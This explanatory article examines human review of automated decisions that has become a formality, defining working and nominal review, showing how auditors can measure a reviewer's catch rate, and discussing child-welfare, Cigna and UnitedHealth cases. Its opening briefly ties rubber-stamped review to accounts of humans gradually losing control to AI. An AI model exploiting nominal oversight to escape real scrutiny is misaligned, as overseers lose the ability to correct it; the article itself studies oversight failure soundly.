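# Human review of automated decisions that continues on paper after it stops working

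## What does it mean for human review to exist only on paper?

In human review of automated decisions, software recommends an outcome and a person has to approve, change or reject it before it takes effect. Benefit offices, insurers, banks, courts, police forces and armies use it, and so do programmers who work with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. In some of these places the reviewer reads the case and corrects the software's mistakes, but in others the review exists only on paper, meaning that a person still clicks through it but the outcomes would be the same if nobody did.

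Laws and AI safety plans rely on a human reviewer, but having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). Some accounts of how humans might gradually lose control to AI also assume that people leave decisions to machines only once the machines are reliable. When review exists only on paper, people may be leaving decisions to machines before that point.

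### One file in a queue

In a hypothetical benefits office, software compares the income claimants declare with the wages employers report, and recommends suspending payment wherever the two disagree. No suspension takes effect until a clerk presses "confirm". One claimant declared no income for May, but her employer reported wages for that month. Marta, a clerk, opens the payslip and the contract, sees that the claimant did work in May, and presses confirm after eleven minutes. Given the same file, her colleague Jonas reads the word "suspend" at the top of the screen and presses confirm after four seconds. The software's recommendation was right, so both clerks reached the correct decision, and an auditor would find the same log entry for each.

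File 4460 comes up later that morning. The claimant's employer paid his March and April wages late, in one sum, in May, and the software has counted the whole sum as income for May. Marta reads the line on the payslip that explains this and rejects the recommendation. Jonas handles the file exactly as he did the first one and confirms the recommendation, so the claimant loses his rent money despite having done nothing wrong. Because most recommendations are right, the two clerks usually reach the same decision.

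The office's rule creates a *formal review*, a step at which rules or procedure require a person to approve, change or reject a system's output. Marta carries out a *working review*, a formal review in which the person's judgment changes outcomes when the system is wrong. Jonas carries out a *nominal review*, which still takes place but no longer changes outcomes when the system is wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions' use of personal data, makes a similar distinction. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reserves the word "meaningful" for involvement that improves the quality of decisions, as opposed to a procedural formality.

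Suppose each clerk handles 1,000 recommendations over five weeks, and 950 of them are right. The software's *reliability*, how often its output is right on the cases it actually handles, is then 95 per cent. This may be lower than in the vendor's tests, because software tested on people with regular salaries will do worse in a town full of seasonal workers. Marta rejects 40 of the 50 wrong recommendations and, by mistake, 10 of the right ones. Her *override rate*, the share of all recommendations that the reviewer changes or rejects, is 5 per cent. Her *catch rate*, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer changes or rejects, is 80 per cent.

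Jonas's supervisor now complains that he never rejects anything, so Jonas starts rejecting one file in twenty at random. His override rate rises to 5 per cent, the same as Marta's. By luck he catches two or three of the 50 errors, a catch rate of about 5 per cent, but he also overturns 47 or 48 correct recommendations. The software alone would have left 50 wrong decisions. Marta's review leaves 20, and Jonas's leaves about 95. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not by itself amount to desirable oversight, and calls for examining individual cases qualitatively as well.

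Jonas may be lazy, or he may be showing *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Experts have this bias too. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with an AI-generated suggestion of how suspicious the image was. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among those with long experience.

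The same could happen to Marta. She gets forty files a day, which take eleven minutes each and fill her working day. If the number grew to four hundred and the rule didn't change, she would at some point stop opening payslips. This is *de facto removal*, the change from working review to nominal review while the rules stay the same. It can happen without an announcement and may have no exact date. *Formal removal* is a change in rules or settings after which no person has to approve the decision, as when a manager alters a setting so that suspensions go out overnight. An office can abolish a review that was catching errors, or keep one for years that catches none, so either kind of removal can happen without the other. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI from public sources, claims that oversight breaks down when people stay in the process under conditions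 that rule out real scrutiny, and not when they leave it. That is too strong, since formal removal can also end a working review, but de facto removal is certainly harder to notice from outside because the reviewer is still there.

### In the loop and on the loop

The usual phrase for a reviewer like Marta is "human in the loop". Mitchell and colleagues trace it to several fields that have since converged: aviation, where a person had to prevent accidents, autonomous weapons, where a person had to authorize an attack, and machine learning, where people's responses served as training material. In the taxonomy that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, a person *in the loop* approves each decision, while a person *on the loop* monitors the system and intervenes in exceptions. (A person "over the loop" sets objectives and looks only at aggregate performance.)

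The practical difference is what happens when the person does nothing. If Marta goes home early, the suspensions wait if she is in the loop but go out if she is on the loop. Moving her from in the loop to on the loop is therefore a formal removal, even if she keeps her desk, screen and job title.

The move is not always a bad one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, recommends it for actions that can be quickly undone and cannot wait for a person, such as temporarily blocking a suspicious network address. An accountable person sets the limits beforehand, a supervisor can veto or halt the system while it runs, and someone audits a sample afterwards. The paper also hypothesizes that, when volume is high, such sampling will catch more errors than requiring a click on every item, but it reports no experiment of its own. The scheme would in any case suit the benefits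 office poorly, because a correction two months later does little for a man who has already lost his flat.

### Quasi-automation and fictional oversight

Regulators were concerned that human reviewers might be there only for show before today's AI agents existed. In guidelines from February 2018, which Spain's data protection authority quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, European regulators wrote that an organization cannot avoid the rules on fully automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies machine-made profiles to people and has no actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as automated.

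Ben Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, gives the name *quasi-automation* to a process that would be fully automated but for the people who rubber-stamp its results. One of his cases is the border police officer whose software picks out passengers from booking records and social media data. The officer is allowed to ignore a tip, but Wagner argues that in practice officers search whomever the system selects, partly because every search also tests whether the system guessed correctly. The officer is then liable for a choice the software made. Wagner finds the same mismatch between responsibility and control in drivers of partly self-driving cars and in Facebook's outsourced content moderators. His evidence is uneven. For the claim that officers follow every tip, he relies on conversations with people who know the work, and he gives no count of tips ignored.

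Wagner's concern was legal as much as practical. Safeguards for automated decisions applied only where no human took part, so a company could avoid them by having someone click to approve each decision. He wanted the safeguards to cover quasi-automation too. The EDPS has since adopted the term and proposes that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organization should treat the system as if it operated autonomously.

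Wagner lists seven signs of quasi-automation. Reviewers may have too little time, too few qualifications, missing information, or poor support for demanding or disturbing work. They may have to adapt to the system instead of the reverse. They may also face heavy personal liability. If a reviewer with little control carries most of the legal blame, Wagner suspects that the organization put the reviewer there to carry it. The last sign is a lack of agency. Wagner expects reviewers to have the authority to change a decision and to use it regularly, and a reviewer who only very rarely disagrees with the machine probably has too little agency.

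This last test is unreliable when the software is good. If the software errs once in a thousand files, a perfect reviewer will reject one file in a thousand and will look very much like Jonas in the statistics. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) write in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that when most outputs go through unchanged, the cause may be a strong model or a ceremonial review, and that nobody should confuse the two.

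The same paper, a perspective piece by Kasneci and Kasneci from July 2026, introduces the phrase *fictional human oversight* for arrangements that look supervised although the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. It does not estimate how common these arrangements are. A month later, *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, distinguished "ceremonial" review, a formal sign-off, from "substantive" review, in which someone questions the evidence and the reasoning.

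These terms overlap with nominal review but don't mean the same thing. Whether oversight is fictional depends on what the reviewer is able to do, while whether review is nominal depends on what happens to wrong recommendations. A clerk who has plenty of time, the full file and a supportive manager but still accepts every recommendation is carrying out a nominal review, though her oversight is not fictional in Kasneci and Kasneci's sense.

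### What a reviewer needs

Sources largely agree on what effective human review requires. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists usable evidence, time, authority and a means of changing the outcome, and describes approval without them as largely formal. Other lists add competence and some protection for reviewers who disagree.

The time a reviewer needs depends on the task. For example, the EDPS notes that it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving than to judge whether it shows an offence. Wagner cites a figure from Frontex, the EU's border agency, that guards have 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. He also cites research in which drivers of self-driving cars needed around ten seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, so they can hardly help in an emergency that calls for a faster reaction.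 At four hundred files a day, Marta has just over a minute for each file, but the work takes eleven minutes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* rules out approval of each item when there is less time than a competent reviewer needs. For ordinary offices, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests a maximum workload for every shift.

Reviewers need evidence that is independent of the recommendation. If Marta's screen showed only the verdict and the software's reason for it ("undeclared income in May"), she could confirm that the reason supports the verdict but not that it is true, and she would suspend the man in file 4460 in good faith. A better explanation from the same system may not help. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions, and their choices got worse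 when a wrong recommendation came with a limited, easily understood explanation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that reviewers write down their own judgment before they see the machine's. Reviewers also can't catch errors in cases that never reach them. Wagner reports that Facebook moderators saw most posts only after the posts had met an automated threshold based on the number of complaints.

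Competence means that Marta could decide the claim if the software were down. The EDPS checklist recommends testing this occasionally by having staff decide without the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls for staff training to include cases in which the system is known to be wrong.

Reviewers have authority when they can reject a decision and the rejection has some effect. If the payment run stops the money before Marta opens the file, her button does nothing. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers had the right to override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

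Even a reviewer with the authority to disagree may be reluctant to use it. She may fear the consequences if she overrides a recommendation that later proves correct, as the EDPS notes, or her office may judge her by the number of files she closes, so that every payslip she opens counts against her. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore defines authority to include being able to override without harm to one's career. The EU's directive on platform work, which covers people who get their jobs through apps, gives staff who check automated systems special protection from adverse treatment, according to Equinet's *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024). Reviewers are still responsible for careless work. Wagner thinks a person's liability for a decision should increase with their real say over it, so that people with little say bear little liability.

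These conditions make a working review possible but do not guarantee one. Following Sterz and colleagues (2024), the EDPS adds that the reviewer must have "fitting intentions", meaning they must want to reduce the risk to the people concerned. Without that intention, Jonas could still press confirm after four seconds, even if he were moved to Marta's desk and given her forty files and her payslips.

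## How can one tell whether a reviewer still affects decisions?

An auditor who visits the benefits office can't observe what Marta and Jonas think as they review files. She has the log, which contains every recommendation and every click, and the override rate is the easiest thing to compute from it. If Jonas rejects one file in a hundred, he may be rubber-stamping the rest, but the override rate alone doesn't prove it.

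### What an override rate can hide

Let *e* be the share of the software's recommendations that are wrong, *d* the catch rate, and *f* the share of right recommendations that the reviewer overrides by mistake. The wrong recommendations she rejects make up e·d of all files, and the right ones she rejects make up (1−e)·f. The override rate *r* is the sum of the two:

r = e·d + (1−e)·f

With Marta's figures, this gives 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.01 = 0.05, or 5 per cent.

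The second term can't be negative, so d can't exceed r/e. Suppose a reviewer overrides 1 per cent of recommendations, or ten files in a thousand. If the software is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, those thousand files contain ten errors, and her catch rate, d, could be as high as 100 per cent. If the software is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, they contain a hundred errors, and she can have caught at most 10 per cent of them.

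The ceiling is only the highest catch rate the reviewer could have. Her ten rejections could all have fallen on correct files, in which case her catch rate would be zero in either case. The auditor can't compute the ceiling from the log, because the log doesn't contain e. To estimate e, the auditor needs competent staff to decide a random sample of files without seeing the recommendation.

A high override rate is no more conclusive. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores calls to a child-welfare hotline. The Associated Press (2022) reported in *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* that researchers found social workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time. With r at one third, the ceiling is above 100 per cent for any software that errs in fewer than a third of cases, so the ceiling rules out nothing.

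The gap between d and f is more informative. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong. In signal detection terms, d is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. A reviewer whose rates are equal is guessing, as Jonas was when he rejected files at random. Marta's hit rate is 80 per cent and her false-alarm rate is about 1 per cent.

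Even with a wide gap, the review reduces the number of mistakes only if e·d is larger than (1−e)·f. Suppose the vendor improves the software until it errs in only one file in a hundred, while Marta's two rates stay the same. In a thousand files she now catches eight of ten errors but overturns about ten correct recommendations. Hers is still a working review, but the office would make slightly fewer mistakes without it. The office may still want to keep her, because paying someone a month too long does less harm than wrongly stopping his rent money.

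### When is a prediction wrong?

All this assumes that someone can tell which recommendations were wrong. In file 4460 that is easy, because the payslip shows when the claimant earned the money. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, call such tasks diagnostic, meaning that a person could in principle know the truth at the time. Much of the software that people review instead predicts outcomes, such as whether a defendant will miss his court date or a child will come to harm. Any forecaster, human or machine, will get some of those cases wrong.

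A Colorado county used a child-protection tool that scores each child from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, report the probabilities behind the scores: less than 0.5 per cent for a score of 1, 14 per cent for a score of 15, and 48 per cent for a score of 20. If these estimates are right, about 52 of every 100 children who score 20 will stay at home during those two years. Suppose a worker decides against investigating one of those 52 and nothing happens. She may have noticed something the software missed, or she may have been lucky, and one outcome can't show which. Checking over thousands of cases whether about 48 per cent of the children who score 20 are removed would test the software's estimates but not the worker's judgment.

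The decision can also affect the outcome used to judge it. The authorities are less likely to remove a child from a home that nobody has visited, so closing a case makes the closure look correct.

A worker may also be right to depart from a sound score. The Colorado tool calculates its score mostly from the family's past contact with child protection and does not use what the caller has just said. State law requires an investigation when a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the family has no history. A child with a long history may get a high score even when the call describes nothing the law counts as abuse or neglect. De-Arteaga and her coauthors therefore warn against treating agreement with a score as a measure of trust in it.

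Measuring a catch rate requires a standard for judging decisions wrong that doesn't depend on how each case turned out. The standard could be the decision of a careful panel with the full file, or the score the software would have produced from correct data.

### Better tests

The easiest test is to compare review time with reading time. The auditor asks a few competent clerks to read typical files and notes how long the fastest careful one takes. If that is three minutes, Jonas can't be reading the payslip when he approves a file in four seconds. But a long review time shows only that the file was open, because Jonas could leave it open while he does something else. Gaube and colleagues say successful monitoring requires that the relevant cues be available and that the overseer notice them and interpret them correctly. A clerk can spend eleven minutes on a file and still misinterpret the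 cues.

If the software treats cases differently above a certain score, the auditor can look for a jump in decisions at that point. For example, a red banner might appear on every file where the unexplained income exceeds 500 euros. A claimant with 501 euros differs very little from one with 499, so if clerks suspend 20 per cent of claimants just below the line and 70 per cent just above it, the banner probably caused the difference. Researchers have used this method to study bail decisions. A jump shows that the software influences decisions near the threshold, but not what clerks do with other cases or whether they resist the banner when they should. The method also needs cases on either side of the line to be alike. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova rejected it for Allegheny County in a later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, because the scores there don't vary smoothly and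 families just above and just below a threshold may therefore differ in important ways.

Random assignment avoids that problem. In a training exercise, the office could give every clerk the same files but show half the clerks the recommendation "suspend" and the other half "continue". If the decisions follow the recommendation, the review is nominal. Nobody could justify showing deliberately false advice in real families' cases, so researchers usually randomize whether staff see the software's output.

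Grimon and Mills did this in the Colorado county for 17 months, with 4,681 children. The teams that decide which reports to investigate could look up the score for a randomly chosen half of households, and saw no score for the others. Teams consulted the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could. Children in the group with scores later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though a difference of that size could be chance (p = 0.068). An index that combined six kinds of hospital visit also improved slightly, and the improvement was just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the index.

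The teams investigated children with high scores about as often as children with low ones, and seeing the score hardly changed that, so they were not simply following it. But the experiment measures what the software adds to people's decisions, while evaluating a reviewer requires measuring what the person adds to the software's. Testing that would require a third group of families for whom the software decided alone, which Grimon and Mills say was legally and practically impossible. They used statistical models to estimate the result instead, which is weaker evidence than the experiment, and concluded that people with the score probably did better than the score would have done on its own.

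Planted errors measure the catch rate directly. A supervisor slips 20 files like number 4460 into Jonas's queue, each with a recommendation she knows is wrong, and counts how many he rejects. If he rejects none, his true catch rate for files of this kind is very probably below 14 per cent, because a reviewer who catches 14 per cent of errors would miss all 20 only about one time in twenty. Researchers have similarly tested software developers with a planted command.

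Planting faulty files tests only for the kind of error the supervisor thought of. A clerk who expects a test may also read more carefully that week, and someone must intercept the planted files before they do harm. In child protection, someone might intercept them too late, and De-Arteaga and colleagues consider a randomized field trial with wrong scores unethical.

Sometimes a system produces wrong recommendations by accident, and reviewers behave as they normally do because nobody has warned them. In Maryland, people made arithmetic mistakes when calculating the sentences that guidelines recommended to judges. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, an earlier study of these mistakes found that judges tended to follow recommendations that were too low for violent offences, but discounted those that were too high. The drawback is that researchers don't choose which cases such accidents affect.

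### The fault at the Allegheny hotline

The best-documented accident of this kind happened in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone calls the hotline there about possible child neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, call workers have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide. During the study period, the tool used records on welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health to estimate the risk that the authorities would place the child outside the home and the risk that someone would report the child again. The worker saw one number from 1 to 20. If the placement score reached 18, she also saw the label "mandatory screen-in", but she could still decide against an investigation if her supervisor approved.

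Some of the tool's live database queries returned zeros where they should have returned a count or a "yes", so the calculation could miss part of a family's history. Most of the scores shown on screen were still correct or close to correct. The county told the Associated Press that the fault had made some scores too high and others too low for more than two years, and that it had since fixed the problem.

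De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the score each worker had seen with the score the tool should have shown. If workers just obeyed the tool, they would investigate calls with the same displayed score equally often, whatever the correct score was. The study used calls from January 2015 to December 2017, 19 months before the tool's launch and 17 months after it. It left out calls without a score, calls that the law required the county to investigate, and families already under investigation, because in the last two groups the workers had no choice to make. This left 11,802 calls.

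Workers investigated 66 per cent of calls with the "mandatory" label, so they departed from the label about a third of the time. When the label was there only because of a fault, they investigated 57 per cent and departed from it 43 per cent of the time. If we count each wrong label as a wrong recommendation, workers caught 43 per cent of these errors, which is only about nine percentage points above the rate at which they rejected the label in general.

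Workers did better when the tool showed too low a score. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30 per cent of the rest. They investigated calls that should have carried the label about equally often whatever score the tool showed, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, since in the same 11-to-15 range investigators opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

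These figures would also fit workers who ignored the tool. But after its launch, workers investigated 71 per cent of the highest-risk calls, up from 58 per cent, while the overall share of calls they investigated stayed about the same. So the tool influenced them, though they didn't follow it blindly.

In their later paper, the same three researchers examined the weaknesses of this evidence more closely. They could partly predict from a family's other data how far off its score would be, so the errors were not random. Families whose scores were too low may therefore have been in more trouble than other families with the same correct score, and workers could have responded to that trouble without suspecting that the score was wrong. The data support the claim that workers used other information, but not the claim that they recognized faulty scores.

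There were also very few wrong "mandatory" labels. The later paper, which prepared the data differently, counts only 41 such calls, and the earlier figure of 57 per cent probably rests on a similarly small number. Workers tended to investigate these 41 calls more often than comparable calls without a label, and the investigations led to services for the family less often. Neither difference was statistically significant by the researchers' own strict standard. They still read the pattern as a hint of automation bias, which is plausible given that workers who disagreed with the label had to go to their supervisor.

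Another gap is that the researchers could judge the quality of a decision only when an investigator had visited the family's home. MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports* quotes a separate evaluation, which found that the tool had increased accuracy for children whom workers chose to investigate and may have slightly reduced it for the others.

Another way to look for the workers' influence is to calculate what the tool would have done alone. Fogliato and her coauthors simulated the tool investigating the highest-scoring calls, up to the same total number as the workers. It would have chosen 66 per cent of the calls that involved Black children and 51 per cent of the others. The workers chose 62 and 53 per cent, a gap of 9 points instead of 15. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic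 Decisions"*, also found that the tool alone would have produced larger racial disparities than the workers did, and the result held when they repeated their analysis with updated county data. The head of the county's human services department called such a comparison hypothetical, since the county never meant the tool to decide alone. It is still the right comparison for judging a reviewer, because it shows that the workers changed who got an investigation, though not that each change corrected an error.

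De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest some reasons the workers did as well as they did. The workers took the calls themselves, could open the correct records, and had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. The researchers leave open whether workers hired after August 2016, who have never done the job without a score, would do equally well.

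## Do insurance doctors, welfare clerks and police officers overrule the software?

The call workers in Allegheny County had talked to the caller and could open the family's records. But at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, doctors signed denials that a program called PxDx had prepared, and former employees say those doctors saw no patient records. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, another news organization, reported this in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), using internal documents and interviews.

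### Cigna's doctors and PxDx

Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it considers each one medically necessary. When a clinic bills for a listed test, software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checks whether the list pairs the test's code with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If it does, Cigna pays without anyone reviewing the claim. If not, the software puts the claim in a batch of proposed denials and sends it to one of Cigna's medical directors, the doctors who decide claims for the company. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so the batches go through a formal review.

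Cigna's medical directors signed whole batches of claims electronically. A former Cigna doctor said that 50 claims took ten seconds. According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes that average, but one medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February. Even if she had worked full time on nothing else, she would have had about ten seconds per claim, too little time to read a patient's records.

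A doctor may need only ten seconds to confirm that two codes don't match, but the software has already done that, and the doctor is there to catch a different kind of error. When Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had persistent bone pain, his doctor ordered a $350 blood test, which showed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor reviewed the records and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. The second refusal suggests that the first doctor might have refused even with more time.

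The documents count denials but don't show how many proposed denials the doctors refused to sign or how many signed denials were mistaken, so they give neither an override rate nor a catch rate. The case for calling this review nominal rests on the time it took and on what insiders said. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team built the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviews the PxDx denials. He saw nothing wrong with that because, in his view, the software picked out claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and having doctors check each one would be an "administrative hassle".

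The history of PxDx also suggests that this review never worked. Processing a denial the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims without checking them. In 2014 it was still paying for every test of the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heart rate and sweating. Cigna's staff estimated that adding this test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and the company added it. PxDx therefore did not replace a working review of these claims. Cigna introduced the doctor's signature along with the software, and if the former employees are right, it was a formality from the first day, which makes PxDx a nominal review without a de facto removal.

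Cigna rejects this account. Cigna Healthcare (2023) said in a statement that July that PxDx is simple software for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. Cigna uses it only after treatment, so the company says it denies nobody care. It also says it pays the vast majority of these claims automatically, that PxDx denials are less than 1 per cent of all its claims, and that in-network clinics should not bill the patient for a denied test. These points matter for how much harm the denials do, although van Terheyden did get a bill. They don't show what the doctor does before signing, and a doctor can rubber-stamp the output of a simple lookup table as easily as a neural network's.

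In a lawsuit that patients brought over PxDx, Cigna says that its medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and approve the denial only if they agree (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). Cigna calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate but gives no other figure.

The lawsuit is still undecided. According to Cigna's part of the same filing, the court dismissed the patients' main claim, for unpaid benefits, because nothing they cited in their health plans required coverage or prohibited a system like PxDx. It let them continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) on the timetable. The stipulation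 also mentions a parallel case in Connecticut. Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the California plaintiffs asked on 30 October to represent a class of 3 million people. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

### Four minutes per case

Some of Cigna's doctors did open the files. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, describe Debby Day, a medical director who left in 2022 after more than 16 years. She handled cases that nurses, not PxDx, had recommended for denial or were unsure about. When she checked the nurses' recommendations against the patients' records, she found mistakes. One nurse had recommended denying a neck ultrasound as unnecessary, but the patient had injured a hip. Another had entered a mother's name instead of her newborn's in a request for an epilepsy evaluation.

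Every month Cigna sent its doctors a dashboard that compared their output. It gave each type of case a "handle time", such as four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. Cigna says this was the average time its doctors took, while Day says it was the most they were supposed to take. The dashboard also gave each doctor a score. The reporters could reproduce the scores of 87 per cent of the doctors by multiplying the number of cases by the handle time and dividing by the hours worked. A doctor with only four-minute cases would therefore need to close 120 in eight hours to score 100 per cent. In October 2020 Cigna told Day to reach at least 70 per cent or risk dismissal, which would have allowed her just under six minutes for each four-minute case.

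The score does not depend on whether a decision was right. Day says she and others asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, but nobody would tell them. She says some colleagues kept up by pasting in the nurse's wording for a denial and moving on, a habit known inside the company as "click and close".

Cigna calls Day a disgruntled former employee. It says it forbids rubber-stamping, has never heard the phrase "click and close", and uses the dashboard mainly to plan staffing, though managers may speak to a doctor whose numbers are far outside the usual range. The article relies heavily on Day, but emails, a recorded phone call and other former medical directors support parts of her account. The article is not evidence of automation bias, because nurses rather than software made the recommendations, but it does describe a reviewer who was catching errors and whose employer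 threatened to fire her over the time this took.

### UnitedHealth's forecasts

Unlike PxDx, which checks a bill after treatment, UnitedHealth's nH Predict forecasts what care a patient will need and for how long, and the insurer can decide to stop paying while the patient is still in a nursing home. The dispute concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the coverage that older Americans would otherwise get from the public Medicare program. The tool belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. It bases its forecast on earlier patients of similar age, diagnosis and health, according to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*. Patients and their advocates in several states noticed that insurers often stopped paying on the day the tool had predicted for discharge.

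That coincidence could mean the forecasts were good, but it is more suspicious when the patient plainly still needs care. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page for STAT, a health news outlet, recounts the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. An algorithm estimated she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. On the seventeenth day her insurer, a smaller company called Security Health Plan, stopped paying, although she lived alone.

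In November 2023 STAT reported that UnitedHealth had pressured its medical staff to end payments in step with the algorithm, according to KFF Health News' *Care Denials By UnitedHealth Were Driven By Algorithms, Staff Allege*. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, adds in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the forecast length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to each patient, staff would have about five hours of leeway on a 20-day forecast. If it applied to the average, they could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's. Under either reading, staff couldn't correct forecasts that were too short overall and still meet the target.

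naviHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, cites its statement that the model was not used to make coverage determinations. Both things could be true, since a person can issue every decision and still be under orders to follow the forecast.

### What successful appeals can show

Families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. One patient, 91-year-old Gene Lokken, had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The complaint alleges that 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. It presents the 90 per cent as the tool's error rate, and Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI* and many others repeated that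 description, although the figure covers only denials that were appealed.

At those rates, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180 of those appeals. If every appeal was decided correctly, 180 denials were wrong and 20 were right, but we don't know about the other 99,800. The share of wrong denials could therefore be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 per cent.

People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't, so 90 per cent is probably too high an error rate for denials in general. But some patients with the strongest cases may have been too ill to appeal, or had no relative to do it for them. A reversal doesn't always prove an error, because the patient's doctor may have sent in a missing document, or the insurer may have decided that fighting would cost more than paying. Even a correct error rate for denials would not be the tool's error rate, because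 it leaves out every patient whose care UnitedHealth kept covering.

A federal audit narrows the range, though for a different decision. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. It found that 19 organizations offering Medicare Advantage had denied 12 per cent of these requests in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 per cent of the denials and won 95 per cent of the appeals. So at least 17 per cent of all denials would be overturned on review, even if every denial that nobody appealed was correct.

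naviHealth processed half of the requests and denied 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent where insurers did the work themselves and 9 per cent at other contractors. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, the insurers reversed 97 per cent. For UnitedHealth's own plans the share was 99.7 per cent, according to Becker's' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. The inspector general concluded that some patients had at first been refused care they needed, and questioned whether insurers trained and supervised their contractors properly.

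These figures cover admission, not length of stay, and the inspector general's summary doesn't mention nH Predict, so they aren't evidence of how good the tool is. But the first review did let through many denials that a second one overturned. We can't calculate the first reviewers' catch rate from these figures, because the wrong denials they stopped never became appeals.

The lawsuit may eventually reveal more. Its surviving claims are about contracts. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the plaintiffs say that an algorithm made them. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works and whether its makers designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce records of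 performance reviews, pay and discipline for the staff who recommend care after a hospital stay, but not the tool's source code or data. UnitedHealth argued that the tool, nH Predict, does not make coverage decisions, and the judge left that question for later.

The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because the contractor and the tool arrived together, the increase can't be attributed to the tool. By August 2026 the parties were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence to the claim that customers had overpaid for their insurance, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026). The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31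 December 2026 to ask for a class action and lists the case as ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

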